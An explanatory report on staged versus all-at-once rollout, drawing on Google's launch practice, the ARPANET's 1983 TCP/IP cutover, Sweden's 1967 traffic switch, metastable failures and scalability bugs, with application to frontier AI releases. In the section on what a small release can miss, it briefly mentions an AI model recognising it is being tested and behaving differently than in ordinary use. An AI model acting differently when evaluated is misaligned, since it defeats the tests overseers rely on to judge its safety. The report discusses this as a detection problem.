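# All-at-once activation and staged rollout in large systems and frontier AI

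## Switching a large system on all at once or in steps

Operators of a large system, such as a web service, telephone network or power grid, can introduce a change for everyone at once, which engineers call a big-bang cutover. Or they can use a staged rollout, extending the change to growing shares of users, machines or regions and deciding at each step whether to continue. Companies that release frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, face the same choice.

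Suppose that ten million people use a phone app, and that each copy contacts the maker's servers every 600 seconds. Together the phones send about 16,700 requests a second, and the servers can handle 25,000. A programmer then mistypes the interval in an update as 60 seconds. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter on how the company releases software, gives this mistake as the simplest example of an app that harms the servers it depends on. If all ten million phones take the update at once, traffic rises to about 167,000 requests a second and the service fails for everyone. Fixing this is slow because the corrected version has to reach all those phones. If only 1 percent of the phones take the update, traffic rises by 9 percent, to about 18,200 requests a second. A hundred thousand people lose some battery life, an engineer notices the increase on a graph, and the company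 stops offering the update.

All of that saving depends on the engineer checking the servers as the share grows. If the share grew on a timer with nobody checking, the servers would still overload once it passed about 5.6 percent, only later than in an all-at-once switch.

A canary is the small part of a live system that gets a change first, for comparison with the rest. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Rollback means returning to the previous version after a change goes wrong. At Google, a new server program might go to a few machines in one datacenter, then to every machine there, then to machines worldwide, with a period of observation between steps. Google's installation tools typically monitor the new program for a while and roll it back automatically if it malfunctions.

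### What can be staged

Builders can stage the components of a system, the people or machines exposed to it, or the functions it offers them.

The vocabulary for components is the oldest, and much of it goes back to Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*. The second edition (Myers, Sandler and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways to assemble a program from its modules, the separate pieces of code that call one another. In "big-bang" testing or integration, programmers test every module alone and then combine them all at once. In incremental integration, they add each module to the set they have already tested. To test a module alone, a programmer must write dummy versions of the modules that call it and the modules it calls. Incremental integration replaces some of these dummies with real, tested modules, so it takes less work. In the third edition, Myers (2012) also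 judges it superior because programmers find mismatches between modules earlier and can trace errors to their source more easily.

The web made it easier to release a change to some users before others, because a company can change the software on its own servers whenever it likes. Google, which counts any new code with an externally visible effect as a launch, has sometimes made 70 launches in a week. *Canary Release* (2014), a short article on releasing changes this way, lists several ways to choose the first users: a random sample, the company's own employees, one region, or one brand. The practice was older than the name "canary release", and some engineers knew it as phased or incremental rollout. Google has also capped the number of new sign-ups per day and let existing users invite a few friends.

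A developer can hold back a function even after users have the software. Google ships the code for a new feature inside a phone app, leaves it dormant, and turns it on later from the server. If the feature causes problems, engineers can switch it off without replacing the app on every phone. For AI models, the term "staged access" means releasing a model to selected users, or with limited functions, before general release.

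These choices are independent of one another. According to *Canary Release*, Facebook's first canary reached only the company's employees but had every new feature turned on. A system can also be integrated in steps and still take on a large number of users all at once. Keyhole, the Google service that supplies satellite pictures to Google Maps and Google Earth, was already in everyday use when the company used it for a website that tracked Santa Claus. On Christmas Eve 2011 it received 25 times its normal peak traffic, more than a million requests a second. Nobody could move the date, so the engineers had built in switches to turn off parts of the site if the servers began to fail. They would have learned from incremental integration whether the parts worked together, but little about whether they could handle that much traffic.

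### The case for steps and the case for one moment

A staged rollout limits how many people a fault can hurt. It also makes causes easier to find, because if errors rise only on the servers that have the change, the change is the likely cause. Google runs many changes in parallel, each on a few servers or users, and engineers can reverse any one of them without affecting the others. Staged rollouts also help measure real demand, which planners estimate poorly. Some Google launches drew up to 15 times the traffic the company had first estimated, and opening in one country first gives some warning of such surges.

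A staged rollout keeps two versions in service for a time. Databases and servers must support both until the last user has moved, and the maker doesn't control when that happens if the software runs on people's own phones and computers. Thaler (2017) describes a security risk in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a document of the board that oversees the internet's architecture: an attacker can choose whichever version is weaker. The overlap can also last a long time, and people may keep installing the old version during it. If the new version benefits users only when many others have it, each party has a reason to wait for the rest unless a date is fixed for everyone to switch.

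The choice between switching all at once and in steps depends mostly on whether the old and new systems can work together. If they can, Thaler notes, different parties can switch at different times, and staging is easy. Otherwise, planners must choose between a "flag day", on which the new mechanism replaces the old at once, and a period of coexistence, often with translators between the two. Thaler considers flag days impractical or even impossible when many parties are involved. Yet the best-known flag day in computing took place on a network with a few hundred addresses and many independent owners, though its history is more complicated than the term suggests.

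### The ARPANET, 1 January 1983

The US Defense Department's research agency began installing the ARPANET, a network linking research computers, in 1969. The computers exchanged messages using a protocol, or set of rules, called NCP. They were due to switch on 1 January 1983 to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses. A computer with only NCP could not communicate directly with one that had only TCP/IP.

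The network's managers announced in July 1980 that the new protocols, TCP/IP, would replace NCP over the next three years (Haughney 1980, *ARPANET Newsletter*). Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, assumed that the hosts, the computers attached to the network, could not all convert at once. New hosts were to have TCP/IP only. Most existing hosts would run both protocols for a time, and a few relay hosts would pass mail, files and remote logins between hosts that had only NCP and hosts that had only TCP/IP.

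Postel also estimated how heavy relay traffic might become by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, since every such pair needs a relay. If *N* hosts switch directly from NCP to TCP and a share *p* of them has done so, the product is *N*²*p*(1 − *p*). It is largest at the halfway point, where 200 hosts give 10,000. Postel expected most hosts to run both protocols, so his projection peaked at only 3,825, in September 1982. He called the estimate speculative, and it may well overstate the load. Still, it correctly places the main burden of a mixed system in the middle of the transition, and it shows that this burden can grow faster than the system because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of hosts.

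The managers then rehearsed the switch. A BTW Media history based on the network's newsletters and technical notes describes a test on 1 October 1982 in which the switching computers rejected all NCP messages for four hours. The managers announced 24-hour repeats for 15 November and 13–14 December. In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, Cerf (2009), who had pushed for the change from the start, remembered only two such cut-offs, made "to show we could do it". Unlike a canary release, which changes a small part of a system first, a rehearsal like this changes the whole network, but only for a few hours. It can expose a forgotten dependence on NCP that a site's own tests would miss.

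The hosts were far from ready. For *Who Talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1982) tried on 7 December to connect to the 130 hosts that the official table listed as offering remote login over TCP, and 64 accepted. Another 35 were dead, though some may just have been switched off. In *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982), a set of notices at Carnegie Mellon University, Howard Wactlar warned that hosts without the new protocol would "effectively go off of the network".

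On 1 January 1983, a filter in the ARPAnet's switching computers dropped NCP messages. Cerf (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, relays the recollection of Andy Malis, who wrote the filter and kept a list of the hosts that had received extensions. According to BTW Media, the list had 44 entries in mid-January, 25 of which were due to convert on 1 February. Hosts therefore converted gradually, although NCP was withdrawn suddenly, with some exceptions. A few sites were down for as long as three months, according to Living Internet.

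A 1985 National Research Council report, summarised by BTW Media, credited the testing with keeping the network usable and said service took a few months to return to normal after the switch. But the machines that provided shared services needed a great deal of tuning, because two years of preparation, with rehearsals of a day at most, had never put them under a full load of users for an extended period.

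### Sweden, 3 September 1967

Roads have no equivalent of the relay hosts that connect computers using old and new network protocols. If some drivers keep right while others keep left, they will meet head-on. Sweden, with 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, therefore changed sides all at once, at 5 a.m. on a Sunday. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* describes the preparations as an American road official saw them.

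Sweden did as much of the work as it could before switching to right-hand driving. Workers put up new signs and covered them, and painted white lines on roads where drivers still followed the yellow ones. Bus companies bought 1,500 vehicles with doors on both sides, which could operate before and after the switch, like a network host that supports both the old and new protocols. A few things had to wait. Engineers did not want to install detectors for right-hand traffic while cars still drove on the left, so most of Stockholm's traffic signals ran on fixed timings at first.

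The planners also considered letting drivers practise, but decided against it after a simulator experiment. People who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had stayed on the left throughout. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad supported this finding. Both a partial rollout and a rehearsal would therefore have been dangerous for drivers. The authorities instead tried to reduce the risk of the switch itself. They stopped traffic for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 in Stockholm, lowered the speed limits, and posted nearly 150,000 volunteers at crossings.

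Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right went well. In the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the seasonal average and total accidents were about average, though cyclists and moped riders had more injury accidents than usual in the first weeks. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the switch itself, because lower speed limits and several new traffic rules were introduced at about the same time. Popular Science compares 1,077 road deaths in 1967 with 1,313 in 1965, but Swedes were still driving on the left for eight months of 1967, and deaths gradually rose again in later years. The same article quotes the safety researcher Christina Rudin-Brown on one advantage of everyone switching together, which was that drivers half expected others to stray to the wrong side. In an official survey, the average driver had done so at least once.

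Sweden is also an example of the drawbacks of waiting. The estimated cost of the switch rose from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 215 million in 1959, and the final figure was over 600 million. Inflation must account for some of that increase, but so must the buses, signs and junctions built for driving on the left in the meantime. Most Swedes already had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view for overtaking while traffic kept left. According to Popular Science, the economist Felix Rösel estimates that an earlier switch could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

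### Whether the part behaves like the whole

Staged rollout, where possible, protects people only from faults that appear in the part of the system that has the change. The app that contacts its servers too often is an easy case, because traffic rises visibly when only 1 percent of phones have the change. In a harder case described by Google, a service wrote a debugging record whenever a backend machine returned an error, and writing the record took more computing than handling a normal response. Once the service was overloaded, requests timed out, and writing the records took up more processor time, which caused more timeouts until the service stopped working. Under a light load with few errors, an engineer watching the service would have seen little sign of the fault.

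Some serious failures appear only when a system is near full size. It is an open question how common they are, and whether developers can find them beforehand through a smaller release, a rehearsal or a forecast. For a frontier AI model, this determines how much its developer can learn from the first few thousand users about what the model will do when it has many millions.

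## What a partial rollout can detect in theory

Some failures have the same small chance of occurring in every conversation, phone call or request, however many other people are using the system. A small release can reveal these failures if it runs long enough, and simple probability gives the time needed.

### Rare failures

Let *p* be the chance that one conversation with an AI model goes wrong, and let a trial consist of *n* conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

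Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million conversations. In a trial of 1 million conversations, the developer has about a 10 percent chance of seeing one. In a billion conversations after release, users will get about 100 such answers. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one before release, the developer would need a trial of 30 million conversations.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a developer has observed no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For a million conversations without a failure, the limit is about 3 per million, so a billion conversations could still produce 3,000 dangerous answers.

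In *Inside the Trap*, Valse and Jannesari (2026) did the exact calculation for servers that run AI agents. Such servers can get stuck in a slow state, and none of the 50 stuck runs freed itself. They put the chance of escape during a run below 5.8 percent, while the shortcut gives 3/50, or 6 percent. They also noted that some runs shared the same random inputs, which weakens the assumption of independence. Product trials have this problem too. If one company sends 100,000 nearly identical conversations, the developer learns little more from them than from a handful.

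Somebody must also recognise the failure. If users report only one dangerous answer in ten, the chance of a report during the million-conversation trial drops to 1 percent, and a trial with no reports puts an upper bound of 30 per million on the failure rate. Failures that look like everyday errors are even harder to find. If 1 request in 1,000 already fails, a million requests will produce about 1,000 errors, give or take 30, so counting errors will not reveal a few extra ones.

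The choice of participants can matter more than their number. Suppose the dangerous answer comes up only in one language, once in 1,000 conversations, and 1 conversation in 10,000 is in that language. The overall rate is still one in 10 million. A trial among speakers of other languages would never reveal the failure, but 3,000 conversations in that language would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. Researchers have also tried to forecast rare behaviour in AI models from samples much smaller than the models' eventual use.

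If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations, the first one comes on average around the ten-millionth conversation, whether the model is open to 1 percent of users or to all of them. Staging reduces the number that follow. If full service means 100 million conversations a day, and the developer takes a day to notice the first failure and withdraw the model, users will get ten more dangerous answers on average in a full release and one more in a 10 percent release. But a smaller release takes longer to reach the first failure, since 10 million conversations take a day at 10 percent and ten days at 1 percent.

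### Failures that depend on the share exposed

With other failures, the chance that something goes wrong for one user depends on how many others have the change. Suppose a new version of an app makes two calls to a shared database for each page instead of one, and the database can carry 1.5 times today's load. If a share *s* of users has the new version, the load is 1 + *s* times today's. A 1 percent canary raises the load by only 1 percent, but the database reaches its limit when half of users have the new version, and a full release would need a third more capacity than the database has.

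An engineer who watches only the total load may well miss the first step, because ordinary traffic can vary by more than 1 percent from day to day. Counting database calls per page works much better, since the canary makes twice as many as the rest. Comparing response times between the two groups would not reveal the danger, because they share a database, and a heavier load slows both. Statisticians call this interference. The users who have the change affect those who don't, so the difference between the groups understates what the change will do once everyone has it.

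Once the engineer knows about the doubled calls, the database load is easy to forecast. It will be 1.05 times today's load at 5 percent of users, 1.25 times at 25 percent, and 1.5 times at 50 percent. For the forecast to be right, later users must behave like the first ones, each page must put the same load on the database as total load grows, and the engineer must know how much the database can carry, though that figure is often a guess.

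Response time rises more and more steeply as load approaches capacity. In the textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and one server handles them in turn, the average response time is the service time divided by the unused fraction of capacity. For the database in the example, that is 3 times the service time today, 3.06 times with the 1 percent canary and 3.75 times at 10 percent. At 50 percent, the queue in the model grows without limit, whereas a straight line through the figures for today and 10 percent would give about 6.75 times. An engineer who paused the rollout at 25 percent would get some warning, because the response time there is 6 times the service time, which is already above that line.

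Retries, the repeat requests that programs send when they get no answer, rise more abruptly. *RetryGuard* (2025), a paper on controlling retries in cloud services, derives a very sharp increase at the point where load reaches capacity. A count of retries is therefore a reliable sign that an overload has begun, but a poor guide to how close the system is to one.

A system may show no symptoms before it reaches a hard limit. If a program has room for 65,536 open connections, the last of them works as well as the first, and the next one fails. An engineer can see the limit coming by counting connections, but not by watching errors and response times.

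### Failures that outlast their cause

In the database example, the operator can fix the problem by rolling back the new version. But some overloads continue after their cause has gone, because the overloaded system creates extra work for itself. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named these metastable failures and proposed a common framework for them. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, recommends the paper in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering and operations research already knew such problems well.

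*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the framework with a database that can answer 300 requests a second. In front of the database, the operator puts a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that can answer 90 percent of requests. The service now accepts 3,000 requests a second, of which only 300 reach the database.

Below 300 requests a second, the database could answer every request without the cache. In the framework this is the stable state, in which the system recovers from any temporary overload. Between 300 and 3,000 requests a second, the system is vulnerable. It still works well, and operators choose to run it there because staying below 300 would waste capacity.

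Now suppose the cache restarts empty while 3,000 requests a second are arriving. This restart is the trigger. All the requests go to the database, which gets ten times what it can handle, and nearly all of them time out before an answer arrives. The application fills the cache only with answers it receives from the database, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues. This is the sustaining effect. An hour later the cache works and the number of users is the same as the day before, but the service is still down. It has entered the failed state, permanently overloaded and doing almost no useful work. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop as the root cause because many triggers can start it, and Brooker agrees.

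Huang and colleagues extended the framework after reading hundreds of published incident reports. The original version mostly had a rise in load as the trigger and extra work as the sustaining effect. The reports also contained triggers that reduced capacity, such as a bad configuration, and loops that kept capacity low, as in the cache example. Either trigger can start either loop. The researchers also gave a formula for the load below which a system is safe:

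safe load = normal capacity ÷ (*w*_L × *w*_C)

Here *w*_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and *w*_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. For the cache, *w*_L is 1 and *w*_C is 10, so the safe load is 3,000 ÷ 10 = 300. If programs retry a failed request at most twice, the load can triple, so the system is safe at loads below a third of its capacity. If they retry without limit, *w*_L has no upper bound, so no load is safe.

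Above the safe load, the outcome depends on how far the loop has progressed when the trigger ends. A system running at half its capacity recovers if the loop has not yet doubled the load or halved the capacity. At 80 percent of capacity, the margin is a factor of 1.25. The longer the trigger lasts, the more the loop can amplify it, so if engineers are slow to fix a small fault, fixing it may no longer help.

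A canary is a poor way to find out how vulnerable a system is, because a vulnerable system runs just as well as a stable one until a trigger comes. A canary can even make a change that increases vulnerability look like an improvement. Brooker gives the example of retries, which lower the everyday error rate and so look good on the weekly charts. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 fails for random reasons. With three retries, only 1 request in 100 million fails altogether, so the change would look very good in a canary comparison. But the load can now reach four times the original, so the safe load has fallen from the system's full capacity to a quarter of it.

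### Why rollback may not end the failure

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates about the smallest system that can fail in this way. One server handles an average of 10 requests a second, and clients send 9.5. A client that has waited 9 seconds for a response resends the request, up to three times. The clients send 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then return to 9.5, but the queue is still full ten minutes later.

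The server handles 10 requests a second, so a request that joins a queue of more than 90 waits over 9 seconds. By then the client has stopped waiting and sent a copy. The server therefore works on answers that nobody will use, while the copies keep the queue long. When the researchers cut new requests to 8 a second, the queue drained quickly. Without retries, the queue couldn't get stuck this way, because a simple queue drains whenever load is below capacity and grows whenever load is above it.

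Suppose a faulty release caused the surge and the operator rolled it back at the end of the 200 seconds. The load would return to 9.5 requests a second, but the server would stay stuck because the rollback removes the trigger without stopping the loop. To stop the loop, operators have to cut the load below the safe level, add capacity, or change a rule such as the number of retries. A rollback helps if the release itself created the loop, for instance by raising the number of retries from one to five, though a long queue may remain.

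AI services have a version of this trap. An AI agent, which works through a task by calling software tools, sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step. The server caches the results of its earlier work so that it doesn't have to process the same text each time. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran 12 pairs of tests. Both servers in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, but one also received extra sessions for five minutes. In nine pairs, only the server with the extra sessions became slow and stayed slow for the rest of the 90-minute run. Both servers collapsed in two pairs, and the server without extra sessions never collapsed alone.

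The extra sessions had taken up so much of the cache that each agent's earlier work was gone before its next step. The server had to reprocess whole conversations, so every session lasted longer and more sessions competed for the cache. Huang and Liu found that making new sessions wait restored one of seven stuck servers, while suspending some of the running sessions restored all seven within six minutes.

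They also found that a rollback could cause the problem it is meant to fix. Restarting a server, or loading a different version of a model into it, empties its cache. When they did this at normal load with no extra sessions, one server in five got stuck. Returning every server to the old version at once is therefore risky, and operators would do better to let sessions back in gradually while the caches refill.

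### Predicting the trap

Engineers could look for metastable failures by putting a real system under heavy load, but they would have to try many settings and many random sequences of requests, and each test can take a day or more. The tests may also do damage. Huang and colleagues describe a load test, run on a busy day at Twitter, that set off a metastable failure in which the software spent more and more of its time clearing unused memory.

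Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) proposed a faster search in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*. They start with a mathematical model that tracks only the queue length and the number of requests waiting for a retry, and it gives a rough answer in seconds. They then check the suspicious settings in a simulation, which takes minutes, and in a dummy service on Amazon's real infrastructure, which takes hours. They test the real service last.

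One example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds before retrying, up to five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests a second, the server recovers if its queue is limited to 35 requests, but gets stuck if the limit is 150. The reason is again the waiting time, which is at most 3.5 seconds in the short queue but can reach 15 in the long one, longer than clients wait before retrying. The longer queue is therefore more dangerous, even though the server turns fewer requests away. The model predicted this and the simulation confirmed it. The dummy service failed in much the same way, although the share of requests that were retries was 20 percent higher than in the simulation.

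This example, like the one from Alvaro and colleagues, has a single server. In their experience with industrial services, models of three servers or fewer reproduce many metastable problems. So these failures need a heavily loaded system, but not a large one. A small copy with its own database and cache can fail the same way as the original if it carries its full share of traffic, but a small copy with plenty of spare capacity will look safe. A 1 percent canary that shares its database and cache with the rest of the system can't fail this way by itself.

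Others have tried to find the weakness in a system's design without running it. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to cycles among components that would each settle down if left alone. For example, a client's retries add to a server's queue, and working through that queue delays the client's requests. Testing either component alone would not reveal this cycle, which is another reason to integrate a system step by step.

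Farahbakhsh and colleagues also think earlier work focused too much on overload. At a large gaming platform, they found a metastable failure in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Their method is to prove that a system will settle after any shock from a stated class, such as any number of crashed machines. The engineer then doesn't need to know where the weakness is, but the proof covers only the shocks the engineer thought to include.

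Three groups published tests on servers for AI agents in November 2026, and the results give some idea of how well prediction works. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) doubled the arrivals at a server for ten minutes. Over the following hour, its useful output was about 88 percent lower than without the surge. The usual measures of load had given little warning, and before the surge the server was using only a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts. The same server recovered within 20 minutes after a surge of 33 percent, so an engineer who had tried only that surge would have had no reason to expect the collapse.

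Lu and colleagues then built a model that compares the size of the cache with the server's other resources. They applied it to 36 simulated deployments, and the cache failed first in 17 of them. The model identified all 17 and gave false alarms for 8 of the other 19. This makes it useful for deciding which deployments to test, especially as a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. However, the test was fairly easy, because the researchers had set the model's figures for resource use to match the simulator's.

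Predicting when a server will collapse is harder. In Valse and Jannesari's tests, servers always survived bursts of 25 and 40 sessions and always got stuck after bursts of 60 and 100, while a burst of 50 left one server in three stuck. Huang and Liu saw bursts of 11 and 13 sessions cause a collapse when a burst of 17 did not, so the state of the server when the burst arrives matters too. They predicted recovery more accurately. From separate measurements, they calculated that a stuck server could clear its backlog only if fewer than about 0.013 new sessions arrived per second, and in tests the actual limit was between 0.010 and 0.014. A healthy server could handle about 0.05 per second. But they predicted that a healthy server would slip into the slow state by itself ten times sooner than it did.

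### Many parts that affect one another

These examples all involve only one or two loops, but a power grid or a cloud service has thousands of parts that affect one another. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), the physicist turned ecologist Robert May gave a mathematical answer to whether adding parts can be enough to make a system unstable.

May imagined *n* components in balance. After a small disturbance, each would return to its normal level by itself, at a rate of 1. Each component also affects any given other one with probability *C*. The strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. For large *n*, May's condition for the whole system to return to balance is

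*σ*√(*nC*) < 1.

If the left side is above 1, some small disturbances will almost certainly grow.

If *σ* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.05, each component in a system of 100 is affected by about 5 others, and *σ*√(*nC*) is 0.45. It reaches 1 at 500 components and 1.41 at 1,000. A system of 1,000 components would therefore be unstable even though a version a tenth of its size was stable and no individual component had changed. In the model, the time a system takes to recover from a small disturbance is proportional to 1/(1 − *σ*√(*nC*)), so it is about five times as long at 400 components as at 100. An engineer who measured recovery times at each stage of growth would see them lengthen before the system became unstable.

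Real systems differ from May's in ways that can greatly raise or lower the limit. With a fixed *C*, each new component adds connections throughout the system. If engineers instead connect each component to about five others regardless of the system's size, *nC* stays at 5 and stability no longer depends on size. The assumption that effects average zero is also strong, because it lets helpful and harmful effects partly cancel. When servers fail and pass their work to the rest, all the effects push in the same direction. If every effect in the example were +0.2, the condition would become 0.2*nC* < 1, and the system would be unstable above about 100 components instead of 500.

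May's condition also covers only small disturbances. The database with the cache would satisfy it, because the database recovers from a slightly busier minute and fails only after a large shock. For these reasons, putting a real service's figures into the formula would not give a reliable result. As in May's model, though, a scaled-down test of a real service can mislead when each part has fewer neighbours in the test than in the full system.

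### What would reveal each kind of failure

A small release can miss some failures for reasons unrelated to load. One example is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share a rule, component or input. Suppose that 1,000 machines each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, an operator who watches 10 of them for 30 days has a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Now suppose instead that all the machines depend on one component that has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day and stops every machine when it does. The average number of failures is still ten a day, but the chance of seeing one in 30 days is only 26 percent. Watching all 1,000 machines would not raise that chance, because they all fail on the same days, so *n* in the detection formula is now the number of days.

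A partial release can't reveal faults in code that never runs during the trial. If a program has code for moving its work to another city when a datacentre fails, and no datacentre fails during the trial, then *n* is zero for that code even with a million users. Engineers can test the code by causing such a failure on purpose. The ARPANET's managers did something similar when they temporarily blocked the old protocol in the months before its withdrawal.

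A slow fault can take longer to cause a failure than the trial lasts. A server that loses 1 percent of its memory each day, and has 30 percent free, will run normally through a week-long trial and stop after a month. An engineer who records memory use will see 7 percent disappear in the week and can work out when the rest will run out. Error rates and response times might not change until the server is about to stop.

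People and models may also respond to a release in ways that change *p*. Attackers have more to gain from a product with 100 million users than from one with 10,000, and they learn methods from one another. Users find new purposes for a product and come to rely on it. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently than in ordinary use. In such cases, a long trial without failures is weak evidence, because the 3/*n* rule applies to later use only if *p* stays the same after the trial.

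| Kind of failure | Why a small release can miss it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Too few trials, or the wrong participants | About 3/*p* trials with good reporting, or a search among the inputs most likely to cause the failure |
| Shared load and feedback | The load is far below the limit, or no trigger occurs | Cost per user compared with measured capacity; models and load tests that include a surge and the hour after it |
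| Interactions among units | Each unit has fewer neighbours than it will have at full size | Larger tests with the full system's pattern of connections; recovery times at each stage |
| Common-mode triggers | The trigger doesn't occur during the trial, and later reaches every unit at once | A search for shared components and inputs; tests that imitate the trigger, such as setting clocks forward |
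| Untriggered code paths | Ordinary use never runs the code | Deliberate failures and rehearsals |
| Slow effects | The trial ends too soon | A longer trial, or a record of the quantity that is running out |
| Responses by people, attackers or models | They have had less reason, time or opportunity to respond | Testers who act as attackers; tests that a model can't tell from ordinary use; continued monitoring as the release grows |

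## Surveys of failures: how many need a large system

Users and developers of open-source software record faults in public issue trackers, often with a long discussion of the cause, and large companies publish reports on their worst outages. Several groups of researchers have read thousands of these records to find out what causes failures in distributed systems, which run across many machines. Their results seem to conflict. One group found that three machines are enough to reproduce almost any failure, while another collected hundreds of faults that appear only in large systems.

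### Failures that three machines can reproduce

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, started from 17,216 reported failures in five systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They kept only serious failures from 2010 onwards and dropped any whose reporter was also the developer assigned to fix it, since those had probably come up in testing. From the rest they drew a random sample of 198 and worked out how many nodes (machines running the software) it takes to produce each failure.

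One node is enough for 37 percent of the failures, two for 84 percent and three for 98 percent. The figures are almost the same for the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off most or all users or destroyed most of their data. All but one of the failures needed fewer than ten nodes. The exception was in Redis, which hung when the number of client connections passed an operating system limit, and this took more than 1,024 nodes.

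Yet these failures had typically occurred on large clusters (groups of nodes that work together). It takes an unusual series of events to trigger them. In 77 percent of cases more than one event is needed, and the order usually matters. A large cluster does more varied work and has more kinds of breakdown, so a series that triggers a failure is more likely to occur there.

One MapReduce user found that jobs hung after a rare restart of the program that assigns machines to jobs. The user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to clean up. The developers' code for handling this error contained only a log message and the comment "TODO". The size of the cluster made the repair laborious, but a test with a few machines and one restart would have revealed the fault. Yuan and colleagues found that mistakes in error handling led to 92 percent of the catastrophic failures they studied, and judged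 that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58 percent of them.

### Faults that do need scale

A scalability fault is a defect whose symptoms appear in large installations but not in small ones. In *What Bugs Live in the Cloud*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2014) come closest to measuring how common these faults are. They reviewed all 21,399 issues submitted to six systems over three years, picked out 3,655 that affected real deployments, and classed 2 percent of those as scalability problems. In one, MapReduce took more than seven hours to recover 16,000 failed tasks. In another, 1,000 clients of the coordination service ZooKeeper lost their connections at once. Closing their sessions kept ZooKeeper so busy that it answered other clients too late, and those clients lost their connections too.

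Fewer scalability faults occurred in reading and writing data, because users test those operations all day. The faults were more common in operations that run less often, such as starting a cluster, removing machines or recovering from a breakdown, and a trial with ordinary users may include none of these operations.

Members of the same group at the University of Chicago then looked specifically for scalability faults. Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017), in *Scalability Bugs*, collected 38 faults from seven systems, and all 38 had affected users. They had to search by hand because developers have no common name for such bugs. Stuardo Moraga (2022), in *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems*, went through 110,000 issues from 2007 to 2020 in ten systems and selected 350 faults. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2026) covers the same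 ten systems up to 2024, with more than 199,000 reports. Here too, the researchers first tried a keyword search and had to abandon it.

"Scale" in these collections often means the number of requests or the amount of data rather than the number of machines, so a single machine with a very large table can have a scalability fault. Of the 350 faults in Stuardo Moraga's collection, 39 percent depend on the number of requests, 36 percent on the amount of data, 21 percent on the size of the cluster and 4 percent on the number of simultaneous failures.

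Operators found 61 percent of the 350 faults after deployment, and testers found the other 39 percent. Nearly half of the faults found after deployment stopped at least one node. Testing did much worse on faults that depend on cluster size, nearly all of which were found after deployment. Standard benchmarks and stress tests, which mostly vary the load and the amount of data, each found only about a tenth of the total. Testing may catch more than 39 percent of faults, since a developer who finds one in new code can fix it without filing a report.

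### How Cassandra's nodes declared one another dead

The best-documented scalability faults are in Cassandra, a database that divides its data among many equal nodes. Its nodes monitor one another rather than relying on a central machine. Once a second, every node sends a randomly chosen node a "gossip" message with the latest version number it has for each node in the cluster. Every node raises its own number each second, so a rising number means the node is running. If a node's number stops rising for too long, the others mark it as dead.

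Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues traced a series of bugs in this scheme. In the earliest, removing a node from the cluster made all the others recalculate which parts of the data they would be responsible for. The time this took grew roughly with the cube of the number of nodes, *N*, or more exactly with *MN*³log³*N*, where *M* is the number of changes listed in the message. A cluster of 200 nodes therefore needed at least 64 times as long as a cluster of 50.

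Each node sends one message a second, so each receives about one a second on average. A node can keep up if it processes each message in less than a second. In the researchers' tests, processing took from 0.001 to 4 seconds. A node that needs 4 seconds per message processes only a quarter of them, and the rest pile up. Its own messages then contain old version numbers for the other nodes. Another node detects that a healthy node's number has stopped rising and marks that node as dead, then marks it as alive again when a newer number arrives. Engineers call this flapping, and while it lasts, users may be unable to reach some of their data.

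The trouble starts suddenly because of the one-second limit. Suppose processing a message takes 0.1 seconds in a cluster of 100 nodes. If that time grows only with the cube of the number of nodes, it reaches 0.8 seconds at 200 nodes, which is still fast enough, and passes 1 second at about 215. In the researchers' tests, this bug caused no visible flapping with 128 nodes and a great deal with 256. An operator adding machines in steps and watching for flapping would have had no warning at 128 nodes, but could have seen processing time rising much faster than the number of nodes by recording it at each step.

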